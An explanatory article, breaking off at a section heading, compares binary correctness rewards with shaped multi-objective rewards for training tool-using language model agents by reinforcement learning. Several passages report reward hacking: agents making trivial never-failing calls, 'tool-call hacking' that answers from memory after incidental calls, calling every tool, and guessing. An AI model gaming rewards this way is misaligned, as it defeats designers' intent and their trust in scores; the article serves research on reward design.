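# Binary outcome rewards and shaped multi-objective rewards in reinforcement learning for tool-using language model agents

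## How tool-using agents are trained and scored

A language model agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, several times before it answers. Many developers train such agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers call the score the reward. They call one complete attempt, from the question through all tool calls to the final answer, a rollout. They call the model being trained the policy, because the algorithm treats it as a rule for choosing the next token (a word or piece of a word).

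The simplest reward is a binary outcome reward, which is 1 if the final result of a rollout is correct and 0 otherwise. It does not depend on how many searches the agent made, whether the sources support the answer, or whether the agent guessed. Many researchers therefore add auxiliary terms, which score something other than the correctness of the final result. A reward that combines correctness with one or more auxiliary terms is called a shaped multi-objective reward. Researchers disagree about when these terms help, and most of the controlled comparisons use search agents with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

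### One question, from start to finish

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models from the open Qwen2.5 family to answer questions using a search engine over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. They prompted the model to reason between one pair of markers, write a search query between a second pair whenever it lacked some knowledge, and put its final answer between a third. When the model closes a query, the surrounding program halts generation, runs the search, adds the top three passages to the text and lets the model continue. If the model stops without a query or an answer, the program inserts a short notice that the action was incorrect. The loop ends when the model answers or has used four actions.

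*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question that asks for the city and state where the singer behind the women's fragrance "Curious" was born. This is a two-hop question, because the first passage supplies the singer's name, which the second query needs to find the birthplace. A system that searches once, using only the words of the question, tends to fail.

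The trained 7-billion-parameter agent first reasoned that it had to find the birthplace of the singer who created the fragrance, and searched for "Curious fragrance information". The top passage named Britney Spears. The agent then searched for "Britney Spears birthplace" and got a passage giving McComb, Mississippi. That was enough to answer, but it ran a third search on McComb's location before answering "McComb, Mississippi", which matches the reference answer. A comparison model trained with reinforcement learning but without a search engine took the singer to be Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

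Jin and colleagues interpret the third search as the agent checking its own conclusion. Someone paying for each search might call it waste, but the binary outcome reward is 1 whether or not the search was useful.

### Why training skips the retrieved text

A finished rollout is a string of tokens, some written by the model and the rest returned by a tool such as a search engine. Reinforcement learning raises or lowers the probability of tokens, which makes sense only for tokens the model chose. Developers therefore multiply the training loss by a mask that is 1 for every token the model generated and 0 for every token a tool returned.

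The model can still see the masked text. In *ReToolSQL*, a 2026 paper on an agent that queries databases, later steps can use the returned rows, but those rows contribute nothing to the update. *ReToolSQL* argues that without the mask, training would reward the model for memorising the contents of particular databases. Masking mistakes are easy to miss because they do not crash the training run. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends building the mask piece by piece as the rollout grows and adding checks that stop the program if the mask is malformed.

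Jin and colleagues measured the effect of the mask by training models with and without it, using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm, and testing them on seven question-answering datasets. The 7-billion-parameter model answered an average of 43.1% of questions exactly right with the mask and 34.3% without it. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 30.3% with the mask and 26.2% without it. The larger model did better with the mask on all seven datasets, but the smaller one did slightly worse with it on two hard multi-hop datasets, where its scores were very low either way.

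Tool output may still be useful as training material. *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) examined cold start, the supervised stage that often comes before reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to imitate recorded rollouts. Using 50,000 recorded terminal sessions, the paper compared training on the commands alone with training on the commands and the terminal's replies. The two versions performed about equally well at first. After identical reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the 4-billion-parameter model that had also learned to predict the replies solved 7.2% of tasks on a benchmark of terminal work in a single attempt, against 5.6% for the other. At 8 billion parameters, the model trained on replies solved fewer tasks than the other in a single attempt (11.0% against 12.3%) but more when given sixteen tries (27.0% against 23.6%).

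*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) trains the model to predict tool output during reinforcement learning itself, using a separate loss. Neither approach conflicts with the mask, because the model learns to predict the tool's tokens as facts about its environment, and the reward still applies only to the tokens it wrote.

### Exact match and token F1

A program scores an answer by comparing it with a reference. Search agents mostly use two measures that *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension dataset, helped make standard. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

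Exact match (EM) is 1 if the normalised answer equals one of the reference answers and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It treats the answer and the reference as unordered bags of words and computes two fractions: precision, the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, and recall, the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. The score is their harmonic mean:

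F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Where a question has several reference answers, the best score counts.

Suppose the agent in the example had answered only "McComb". The answer's one word is in the reference, so precision is 1. The reference has two words, so recall is 0.5. Token F1 is then 2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67, while exact match is 0. The table adds other answers to the same question.

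| Answer (reference: "McComb, Mississippi") | EM | Precision | Recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McComb, Mississippi | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| McComb | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Jackson, Mississippi | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Britney Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi | 0 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Houston | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both measures can underrate a correct answer because of its wording. Exact match gives zero to both a correct full sentence and the wrong answer "Houston". Token F1 scores the sentence above "Houston", but it scores the wrong city in the right state higher still. *SQuAD* found a similar problem with human answers. When it scored people's answers against one another, they reached 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, and most of the mismatches came from optional extra words rather than real disagreement.

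Exact match can be used as a binary outcome reward. Token F1 can be used as a graded outcome reward, which also scores only the final answer but allows values between 0 and 1. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) lists checkers for other tasks, including unit tests that a program passes or fails and a second language model that acts as judge where no reference answer exists.

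### How GRPO turns scores into updates

A reward of 1 means little by itself. On an easy question nearly every rollout earns it, and on a hard one it is a rare success from which the model ought to learn a good deal. The algorithm therefore needs a baseline. PPO gets one by training a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the second network. It samples a group of rollouts for the same question and compares each with the rest of its group. The result of that comparison is the advantage:

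advantage of a rollout = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The algorithm makes a rollout's tokens more likely when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. The size of the advantage determines the strength of the update.

Jayadas and colleagues used groups of five, as did Jin and colleagues in their GRPO runs. Take five rollouts on the fragrance question, of which one gives the right answer, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.2. The squared distances from the mean are 0.64 for the success and 0.04 for each failure; they average 0.16, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is 0.4. The successful rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.2) ÷ 0.4 = +2. Each failed rollout gets (0 − 0.2) ÷ 0.4 = −0.5. (Code that divides by four instead of five when averaging the squared distances gives +1.79 and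 −0.45, with the same pattern.)

For 0/1 rewards, Mroueh simplifies the formula so that it depends only on the group's success rate, p. A success gets √((1 − p) ÷ p) and a failure gets −√(p ÷ (1 − p)). The algorithm therefore reinforces successes more strongly when they are rare and penalizes failures more strongly when most rollouts succeed.

| Correct rollouts out of five | Advantage of a correct rollout | Advantage of a wrong rollout |
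|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.00 | −0.50 |
| 2 | +1.22 | −0.82 |
| 3 | +0.82 | −1.22 |
| 4 | +0.50 | −2.00 |
| 5 | 0 | – |

The top and bottom rows are a special case. If all five rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator is zero for each of them. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then 0, and so is the policy gradient for that question. The same happens when all five succeed. A group with identical rewards is called a tied group, and how often groups tie matters a great deal to the case for and against binary rewards.

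Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale of the reward, so scoring right and wrong answers as +1 and −1 produces the same advantages as scoring them as 1 and 0. Both rewards are binary because each has only two possible values.

The other property is that basic GRPO assigns a single advantage to the whole rollout, and every token the policy wrote receives it. In the example, the unneeded third search gets an advantage of +2, the same as the two useful ones. If a failed rollout opened with an excellent query and then misread the passage, the query gets −0.5 along with everything else the policy wrote. Some of this noise averages out over many groups because good queries appear more often in successful rollouts.

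One safeguard remains. The algorithm usually takes several small steps on the same batch of rollouts, and without a limit it could move too far on old evidence. For each token it computes the ratio ρ between the token's current probability and its probability when the policy wrote it. With A for the advantage, it then maximises

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. With the common setting ε = 0.2, the algorithm gains nothing by raising the probability of a good token more than 20% above its old value, or by lowering that of a bad token more than 20% below it. Many recipes also include a KL penalty, which charges the policy for drifting away from a fixed reference model, usually the one it started from. In GRPO the penalty belongs to the loss and not to the reward, so it leaves the advantages alone.

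### DAPO and its length penalty

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used variant of GRPO that makes four main changes. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics, without tools, scored 30% on the AIME 2024 contest with plain GRPO and 50% with the full DAPO recipe.

Yu and colleagues raise the upper clip limit from 0.2 to 0.28. Under the old limit, a token with probability 0.9 can rise to 1, but a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping. Unlikely tokens therefore gain probability slowly, and Yu and colleagues saw the sampled responses for some questions become nearly identical early in training. The higher limit lets the probabilities of these tokens rise further. The lower limit stays at 0.2 because loosening it would let the algorithm push the probabilities of some tokens to zero.

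Dynamic sampling discards tied groups, meaning questions on which all rollouts were right or all were wrong, and keeps sampling until questions with mixed results fill the batch. Each update takes more rollouts, but the model reached the same accuracy sooner because it needed fewer updates.

DAPO's token-level loss averages over all tokens in a group of rollouts at once, so each token counts the same. GRPO first averages over the tokens within each rollout and then over rollouts, so a token in a 100-token rollout counts ten times as much as one in a 1,000-token rollout. Under GRPO, the model therefore learns little from each token of good long reasoning, and the loss only mildly corrects long stretches of repetition or gibberish.

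The last change is a penalty on overlong rollouts. It is zero up to 16,384 tokens, falls linearly to −1 at 20,480 tokens, and stays at −1 beyond that. DAPO adds this penalty to the correctness score, which is +1 or −1, so a correct solution of 18,432 tokens, halfway along the slope, earns 0.5 instead of 1. Yu and colleagues found that a crude penalty for hitting the length limit disrupted training because it could punish sound reasoning just for being long. They first excluded truncated rollouts from the loss, and later introduced the gradual penalty.

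They added the parts one at a time and report the accuracy after each. Leaving out truncated rollouts raised accuracy from 30% to 36%, the higher clip limit raised it to 38%, the sloping penalty to 41%, the token-level loss to 42% and dynamic sampling to 50%. Each gain depends on the parts already in place, so dynamic sampling might not add eight points on its own. These results are also from mathematics, and the parts may behave differently in an agent whose rollouts consist partly of retrieved text.

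The length penalty is an auxiliary term because it scores something other than correctness. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) likewise describes DAPO as adding an overlong reward to GRPO's correctness reward. A team that adopts all of DAPO is training on two reward terms, even if it thinks of its reward as binary. When all rollouts for a question are correct but differ in length, their total rewards differ, but DAPO still discards the group because it filters by correctness. The penalty can therefore act only on questions where some rollouts succeed and others fail.

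Many projects adopt parts of DAPO. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a tool-using agent for mathematics, uses DAPO's higher clip limit and also drops the KL penalty, but otherwise describes its algorithm as GRPO. Some projects use purely binary rewards. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) runs a variant of DAPO on mathematics with correctness as the only reward, and avoids format rewards on the grounds that they can hinder exploration. Jin and colleagues used exact match as the only reward for their search agent. However, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, found that rewards for search agents had shifted from a single outcome towards several objectives.

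Even a reward with no length term may push an agent towards shorter rollouts. Jayadas and colleagues stopped every rollout of their 0.8-billion-parameter agent at 8,192 tokens. A rollout that hits this cap almost never contains a finished answer, so it scores 0. At the start of training, more than 60% of rollouts hit the cap. The researchers suggest that it acts as a hidden length penalty. In every run, the share of rollouts at the cap was almost perfectly correlated (0.98 to 0.99) with the share without a valid answer. The explanation remains a hypothesis because they did not run the control that would show whether the model simply already tended to be brief.

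### What "shaped" can mean

Researchers call a reward "shaped" when it departs from the plain right-or-wrong score, but it can do so in three independent ways.

The score can be binary or graded. Replacing exact match with token F1 makes the reward graded without adding a new objective, and the reward still depends only on the final answer.

Rewards also differ in whether they score the final result or the steps leading to it. A step reward gives credit for an intermediate action, such as one search. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, also describes a version of it that uses step rewards. A second model scores each reasoning step, the algorithm normalises those scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. Tokens in a good early step can therefore receive a different advantage from tokens in the bad steps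 that follow, which is impossible when the whole rollout shares one advantage.

Rewards also differ in how many objectives they include. A reward can score correctness alone, or it can also favor brevity, correct format, few tool calls or good evidence. Adding objectives does not require rewarding individual steps. For example, Lin and colleagues describe a search agent named IKEA that gets a single score at the end of each rollout, with correct answers scoring lower the more searches the agent made.

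| Reward | Binary or graded | What the program scores | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, in Jin and colleagues | Binary | Final answer | Correctness |
| Token F1 alone, in Jayadas and colleagues | Graded | Final answer | Correctness |
| DAPO | Binary for correctness, graded for length | Final answer and total length | Correctness, brevity |
| IKEA, in Lin and colleagues | Graded | Final answer and number of searches | Correctness, few searches |
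| Step version of GRPO, in *DeepSeekMath* | Graded | Each reasoning step | Sound reasoning |

The survey by Lin and colleagues sorts rewards by the last two of these columns. Its "outcome" rewards include one given to an agent for trying again after a failed search, provided the format is valid. That reward does not depend on whether the answer is right, so "outcome reward" in the literature does not always mean a reward for correctness.

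These distinctions affect what an experiment can show. If token F1 beats exact match, that is evidence for graded scores, but it doesn't show whether rewarding format or fewer searches helps. If a reward with step credit and three extra objectives beats exact match, the gain could come from any of these changes or from how the designers combined them.

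## The case for rewarding only the final result

Researchers who favour a binary outcome reward argue that the reward should define the goal and leave the method to the agent. A designer who adds a term for short rollouts, frequent searches or well-formed queries is guessing how a good agent would work. If the guess is wrong, training steers the agent away from methods that would have succeeded. In the fragrance example, a penalty for each search would have discouraged the agent from checking where McComb is, while a bonus for each search would have encouraged unnecessary checks. The right number of searches varies by question, but the designer has to fix the term in advance.

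Extra reward terms also let an agent earn points without completing the task. Some designers reward the share of tool calls that run without an error, and an agent can raise that share by making simple calls that never fail. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the designer meant to encourage. A correctness score gives the agent fewer ways to do this, though it still rewards lucky guesses and is only as reliable as the program that checks the answer.

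### Learning to search from exact match

When Jin and colleagues built Search-R1 in 2025, other researchers had already shown that outcome rewards could improve reasoning without tools, but it was unclear whether such a simple reward could also teach a model to search. Jin and colleagues used exact match as the only reward. They left out a format reward because their models already kept to the format well. They also did not train a neural network to judge rollouts, because large-scale reinforcement learning is sensitive to the form of the reward and retraining such a judge takes extra resources. The prompt specified only the layout of the output. It did not tell the model to reflect or to follow a particular search strategy, so the researchers could observe what the model learned without such hints.

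They trained on questions from two datasets and tested on those two and five others. The strongest baseline on average was retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches once using the question and gives the passages it finds to a model without this training. The table shows the average percentage of exact matches. "Base" models have had only general pretraining, while "instruct" models have also learned to follow instructions.

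| Method | 7 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RAG | 30.4 | 27.0 |
| Supervised training on the same data | 20.7 | 17.6 |
| Reinforcement learning without search (base) | 27.6 | 22.9 |
| Search-R1 with PPO (base) | 43.1 | 30.3 |
| Search-R1 with PPO (instruct) | 38.5 | 32.5 |
| Search-R1 with GRPO (base) | 35.0 | 31.2 |
| Search-R1 with GRPO (instruct) | 39.6 | 33.6 |

Jin and colleagues report gains over RAG of 41% for the larger model and 20% for the smaller one. These are relative gains for the best PPO runs, equal to 12.7 and 5.5 percentage points. But on Bamboogle, a set of multi-hop questions, the smaller model's instruct version scored 26.4% with PPO, below the 32.0% of Search-o1, which relies on prompting alone.

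GRPO learned faster than PPO, but its reward collapsed after many training steps, while PPO remained stable. For the 7-billion-parameter base model, switching from PPO to GRPO with the same reward function lowered the score by eight points. If two papers use different rewards and their results differ by that much, the difference could therefore come from the algorithm.

The best evidence for letting the agent choose its own method is how the 7-billion-parameter base model changed during training. In the first 100 steps, its responses became much shorter as it dropped filler words. They then grew longer because the model searched more often, even though it was not directly rewarded for searching. Its reward rose substantially over the same period.

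Exact match was enough to teach useful searching in these experiments, but they do not show that it was the best available reward, because none of the baselines used the same search agent with a richer one. Controlled comparisons with step rewards came later. The recipe also depends on a model that already follows the required output format. *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (2026) reimplemented it for an agent that queries a knowledge graph, and at the end of training none of 3,531 outputs had a valid format. In *What Broke & Why*, the performance of a search agent trained on correctness alone improved at first, then stalled below that of a smaller published agent.

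### One point for completing the task

*MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied a binary reward to customer-service dialogues, which averaged more than 20 turns. The agent talks to a customer played by another language model and looks up or changes records in a working database. The agent earns 1 if it completes the task according to its instructions, and 0 otherwise.

The paper gives two reasons for this choice. The score does not depend on the course of the conversation or the order of the tool calls, so the agent can reach the right outcome in its own way. The agent also earns nothing for well-formed tool calls alone, which limits reward hacking. Zhao, Wang and colleagues add that elaborate rewards may discourage trial and error.

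They simplified the reward further. Their 165 training tasks came from TAU1-Bench, which originally also gave 0 if the agent failed to tell the customer certain facts, such as how many items of clothing were in stock. They removed this requirement after observing that it hindered the model from learning correct tool use, though they give no figures for the effect. The original score was binary too, so a reward can be binary and still depend on several conditions. The drawback of the simpler version is that an agent can change the right records, leave the customer's question unanswered and still earn 1.

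The researchers first trained the models on about 2,000 example dialogues as a cold start. Reinforcement learning then raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on the retail tasks of TAU2-Bench, a revised benchmark, from 58.2% to 67.3%, and on its airline tasks from 31.1% to 45.4%. The agents also used three general-purpose tools less, including one that transfers the customer to a human, although the reward did not penalize tool calls. In controlled tests, the researchers removed either the cold start or the reinforcement learning but never changed the reward, so the tests provide no direct evidence that a richer reward would have done worse.

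*Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards on the same system, in which one agent writes and runs code to solve small puzzles and another checks the output and decides on the moves. The detailed reward gave credit for progress, such as moving along a shortest path to the goal. The alternative, which the paper calls "outcome-only", removed all such credit.

| Puzzle | Detailed reward | "Outcome-only" reward |
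|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 4 × 4 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes), 6 × 6 | 96.0% | 93.0% |
| Path planning, 10 × 10 | 93.0% | 89.0% |

The hints added at most four points. But the "outcome-only" reward still gave each agent a point for valid format at every turn, the same amount it gave for solving the puzzle. The experiment therefore supports leaving out hints about strategy, but it did not test a reward for correctness alone. Small puzzles with exact rules are also very different from open-ended web search.

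### Tongyi DeepResearch

Alibaba's Tongyi Lab used a correctness-only reward to train a larger agent that answers difficult research questions using the web. The model has 30.5 billion parameters, with 3.3 billion active per token. It can search the web, visit pages, run Python code, search Google Scholar and read files, and in testing it could make up to 128 tool calls per question. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes the reward as "a pure 0 or 1 signal of answer correctness". The team left out a format reward because the cold start had already taught the model the required format.

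The training algorithm is a modified GRPO that uses DAPO's token-level loss and higher clip limit, and always trains on rollouts from the latest policy. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the others in its group, without dividing by the standard deviation. If one rollout in a group of five is correct, it gets an advantage of 1 − 0 = +1 and each wrong one gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, instead of the +2 and −0.5 of standard GRPO.

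In the Tongyi team's preliminary experiments, learning from every failed rollout made training less stable and could eventually cause the policy to collapse. The team therefore left some failures out of the loss, such as rollouts that reached the length limit before giving an answer. Although the reward has only two values, training reinforces correct rollouts, discourages those with wrong answers and ignores some that never reach an answer.

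The team also selects training questions carefully. Before reinforcement learning, it has the cold-started model attempt each question several times and removes those the model always or never answers correctly, since these would produce tied groups. During training, one process identifies questions that have become too easy. Another uses recent versions of the model to search the full dataset for questions that were once too hard but no longer are. When the reward levels off, or after a set number of steps, the team replaces the mastered questions with new ones.

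The team put similar effort into making the tools reliable. A poor search and a good search that failed because the search service was down would get the same correctness score. The training system therefore limits the rate of requests, stores earlier results, retries failed calls and switches to a backup search service when necessary. For quick experiments, the team built an offline copy of the task using a 2024 version of Wikipedia, where the reward rose much as it did on the real web.

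The team concludes from this work that the quality of the data and the stability of the environment matter more than the choice of algorithm. The report shows that the reward rose steadily during training and that the randomness of the policy's choices stayed stable. But it has no table of results from varying the data, the environment and the algorithm separately, so the ranking rests on the team's experience. The claim is also about algorithms and does not directly compare one reward with another.

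The finished agent was competitive with OpenAI's o3 when the team tested it in September 2025. It scored 32.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, against 24.9% for o3. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, it scored 43.4% against 49.7% for o3. These scores are for the whole pipeline, which ends by averaging the weights of several versions of the model, so they do not measure how much the reward contributed.

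### Where the guidance goes

The Tongyi reward does not score the agent's method, but other parts of the training influence it. The examples, the choice of questions and the rules for excluding rollouts cover much of what a designer might otherwise have put into auxiliary reward terms.

| Aim | Possible auxiliary term | What the Tongyi team did |
|---|---|---|
| Valid format | Bonus for correct format | Trained on filtered example rollouts before reinforcement learning |
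| Good plans | Step reward for planning | Trained on synthetic plans, filtered using the facts behind each question |
| Rollouts that fit the available space | Length penalty | Set a length limit and left some overlong rollouts out of the loss |
| Fewer tied groups | Partial credit | Replaced questions that had become too easy |

In an experiment in the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report*, a length limit and the choice of questions together had some of the effect of a length penalty. The team trained three versions of the agent with the same 0 or 1 reward but different limits of 32,000, 48,000 and 64,000 tokens, using questions selected to suit the 64,000-token version. During training, the responses of the 64,000-token version grew longer, those of the 48,000-token version stayed about the same length, and those of the 32,000-token version became shorter. The team attributes the shortening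 to the many questions that needed more than 32,000 tokens, on which the most restricted agent could score only by finding a more concise route. Leaving overlong failures out of the loss would not remove this pressure, because only a rollout that fits within the limit can earn a 1.

Supporters of correctness-only rewards can accept all this and still prefer to give the guidance through examples rather than the reward. Examples influence where the agent starts, and reinforcement learning can later correct a poor habit they teach. But if the reward encourages that habit, further training strengthens it.

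Zhao, Wang and colleagues provide some evidence for the first half of this argument. Their cold start made the models worse at telecom support, a domain their reinforcement learning tasks did not cover. They attribute the decline to habits specific to the examples. Reinforcement learning on retail and airline tasks then lifted all three models above their original scores.

| Model size | Telecom score before training | After cold start | After reinforcement learning |
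|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| 14 billion | 29.9% | 23.5% | 33.4% |
| 32 billion | 24.8% | 19.3% | 28.3% |

The cold start still helped. Trained without it, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 19.3% on a separate test of multi-turn tool use, no better than the untrained model's 19.6%. With both training stages, it scored 28.4%. The binary reward depended on extensive preparation in these projects, even though such a reward may be simple to write down. A team without good examples or a large supply of suitable questions may find it easier to add an auxiliary term.

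### Practice in 2026

Binary rewards remain common in research on search agents. *KnowGPO* (2026) reports that most systems still learn from a binary reward at the end of each rollout. The reward often includes a format check. *BAPO* (2026) describes the typical design as one part for correct format and another for a correct answer. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) calls its reward binary, but gives 1 for an exact answer in valid format, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for invalid format. It uses exact match, arguing that a strict score "eliminates the ambiguity of partial-credit scoring" and pushes the agent towards fully correct answers.

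There is less evidence that large laboratories still train agents on correctness alone. Many do not publish their reward functions, and the Tongyi report, the clearest statement of a pure 0 or 1 reward from a large company, dates from 2025. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, also used outcome rewards that year. *Kimi Researcher* explains that the company chose them to provide "a constant preference in a dynamic training environment". However, the company discounts the reward within correct rollouts, so step i of a correct rollout with T steps receives γ^(T − i), where γ is below 1. If γ were 0.9, the first step would receive 0.73 in a four-step rollout and 0.39 in a ten-step one. The agent therefore learns to prefer shorter routes to a correct answer.

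In 2026, Moonshot moved further from rewarding correctness alone. The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) introduces a system in which a main agent divides a task among sub-agents that work at the same time. Moonshot AI's web page *Kimi K2.5* describes a reward that combines terms for starting sub-agents, the share of sub-agents that finish their work, and the quality of the final result. The first term is meant to stop the main agent from reverting to doing everything in sequence. Training encourages parallel work early on and gradually shifts the emphasis to completing the task successfully, so Moonshot uses the extra terms mainly to get the main agent to start using sub-agents in parallel.

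*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), a July report on a small model for agent tasks, adds rewards for individual turns to the outcome reward. These turn-level rewards score qualities such as the accuracy of a tool call and how much useful information a turn contributes. The developers report fewer repeated errors and better task outcomes. Like the Tongyi team, they select training tasks carefully, but they favour relatively easy tasks with short rollouts because these gave their small model more stable training and larger gains.

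## The case for rewarding more than the final result

Suppose an agent produces four rollouts for the fragrance question, which asks where the singer behind "Curious" was born. In the first, it searches for the fragrance, finds Britney Spears, searches for her birthplace and answers "McComb, Mississippi". In the second, it searches for the fragrance nine times in slightly different words, learns only the singer's name and guesses "McComb, Mississippi". Both rollouts receive an exact-match reward of 1.

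The other two rollouts fail. In one, the agent finds the singer and a page about her life, but answers with Kentwood, Louisiana, where she grew up. In the other, it never searches, assumes the singer is Beyoncé and answers "Houston". Exact match gives both rollouts 0, although the first would have succeeded if the agent had read the page carefully.

GRPO therefore gives the nine repeated searches the same advantage as the two relevant ones. It also gives the good searches in the near miss the same negative advantage as the "Houston" guess. Some of this evens out over many questions, but training does not consistently correct a habit that does not affect accuracy, such as repeating a search.

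Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision*, argue that treating all failures alike makes the model relearn steps it had already mastered. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, argue that treating all successes alike is also a problem, because an agent that learns from shortcuts and lucky guesses becomes less robust.

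### Six qualities that correctness leaves unscored

A correctness score does not measure the format of the output, the choice of tools and parameters, the number of calls, the supporting evidence, partial progress, or the agent's willingness to admit ignorance. Designers have written reward terms for each of these.

Format matters because a program cannot run a tool call with invalid syntax. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, reduces a search agent's reward by up to half, in proportion to the share of malformed calls.

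An agent can also write a valid call to the wrong tool, or pick the right tool and fill in the wrong parameters. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) gives a call about 0.33 points if only the tool's name is right, and about 0.66 if the structure is right but the call fails when run. Partial credit has to penalize surplus calls as well as missing ones. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter chemistry agent learned to call everything when it was rewarded only for the share of reference calls it made. When the reward also included precision (the share of the agent's calls that were in the reference), the agent came within 0.1 of the reference average of 3.15 calls per question.

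Designers do not agree on whether an agent should make more calls or fewer. *Synthesize and Reward* penalizes an agent that makes many more calls than the reference solution. *LexiHorizon* (2026) adds a bonus for making more, because a search engine that depends on exact keywords may need several wordings of a query:

bonus = min(0.005 × number of calls, 0.15) × answer score

With a full answer score, the rollout with two searches would earn a bonus of 0.01 and the one with nine would earn 0.045. The worse rollout gets the larger bonus, though *LexiHorizon* also penalizes repetitive rollouts. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) has a reward term that discourages pursuing the same search goal twice, and *Fathom-DeepResearch* (2025) uses step rewards to control how much its agent explores and verifies.

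Scoring whether an agent used the evidence from its tools is harder than counting its tool calls. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) uses "tool-call hacking" to mean earning rewards for format and correct answers without relying on what the tools return. *Rufus-Air* gives a positive reward only after at least two successful calls, but its developers acknowledge that an agent could make two incidental calls and then answer from memory.

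Zhang, Lv and colleagues reward the agent for its evidence as well as its answer. A language model first splits each training question into single facts with blanks for the unknown names. A fact counts if the agent's final response fills in the blanks, the pages it cites support the fact, and a chain of supported facts connects it to the answer. A wrong rollout earns 0, and a correct one earns 0.7 + 0.3e, where e is its share of facts that count divided by the highest share in the group.

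The fragrance question contains two facts: a singer is behind "Curious", and that singer was born in the city the question asks for. The nine-search rollout can support the first fact but not the second. Because only the second fact links to the answer, neither counts, and the lucky guess earns 0.7.

In the experiments, an agent with 30 billion parameters answered 17.9% of BrowseComp questions correctly when the reward included the evidence term and 16.0% when it covered correctness alone. When both versions could use 128,000 tokens instead of 64,000, the scores rose to 24.8% and 18.9%.

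Zhao, Li and colleagues reward partial progress using information left over from writing the training questions. Programs write many of the questions for search agents by taking a chain of known names and replacing them with descriptions. A wrong rollout earns up to 0.3, depending on how many of those names appear in its reasoning compared with the best rollout in its group. If Britney Spears is the only hidden name, the near miss earns 0.3 and the "Houston" rollout earns 0.

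| Rollout | Exact match | With evidence term | With partial-progress term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two relevant searches, correct and cited | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Nine repeated searches, correct guess | 1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Right singer, wrong town | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| "Houston" without searching | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With this term, a 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 64.2% on seven question-answering datasets, against 61.4% with correctness alone. Raising the term's maximum from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered performance on most of the benchmarks used to test that setting. Zhang, Lv and colleagues later tried the same term on different training data, with mixed results. Their 30-billion-parameter agent fell from 16.0% to 13.1% on BrowseComp but rose from 51.1% to 52.8% on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks. When agents write code, designers can find partial progress without hidden names. *Empowering Multi-Turn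 Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a failed rollout credit if its code resembles the code in correct rollouts.

Finally, exact match gives "I don't know" the same 0 as a wrong answer, so the agent loses nothing by guessing. *R2IF* (2026) rewards a narrow kind of admission. When no available tool suits a request, the model scores as correct only if it writes a set refusal phrase. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a model for judging correctly whether to call a tool. Removing that term lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a test of this judgement from 80.8% to 72.5%. Both terms are easier to apply than a reward for saying "I don't know", because requests that need no tool can be labelled in the training data.

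Most of these terms score something a program can check instead of the quality the designer wants. In *SEARL*, Feng, Song and colleagues (2026) reward a plan if a program can parse it into subtasks, but a poor plan can pass that test. They warn that simple step rewards invite reward hacking and often have no reliable connection to the quality of the reasoning.

### How ToolRL scores a tool call

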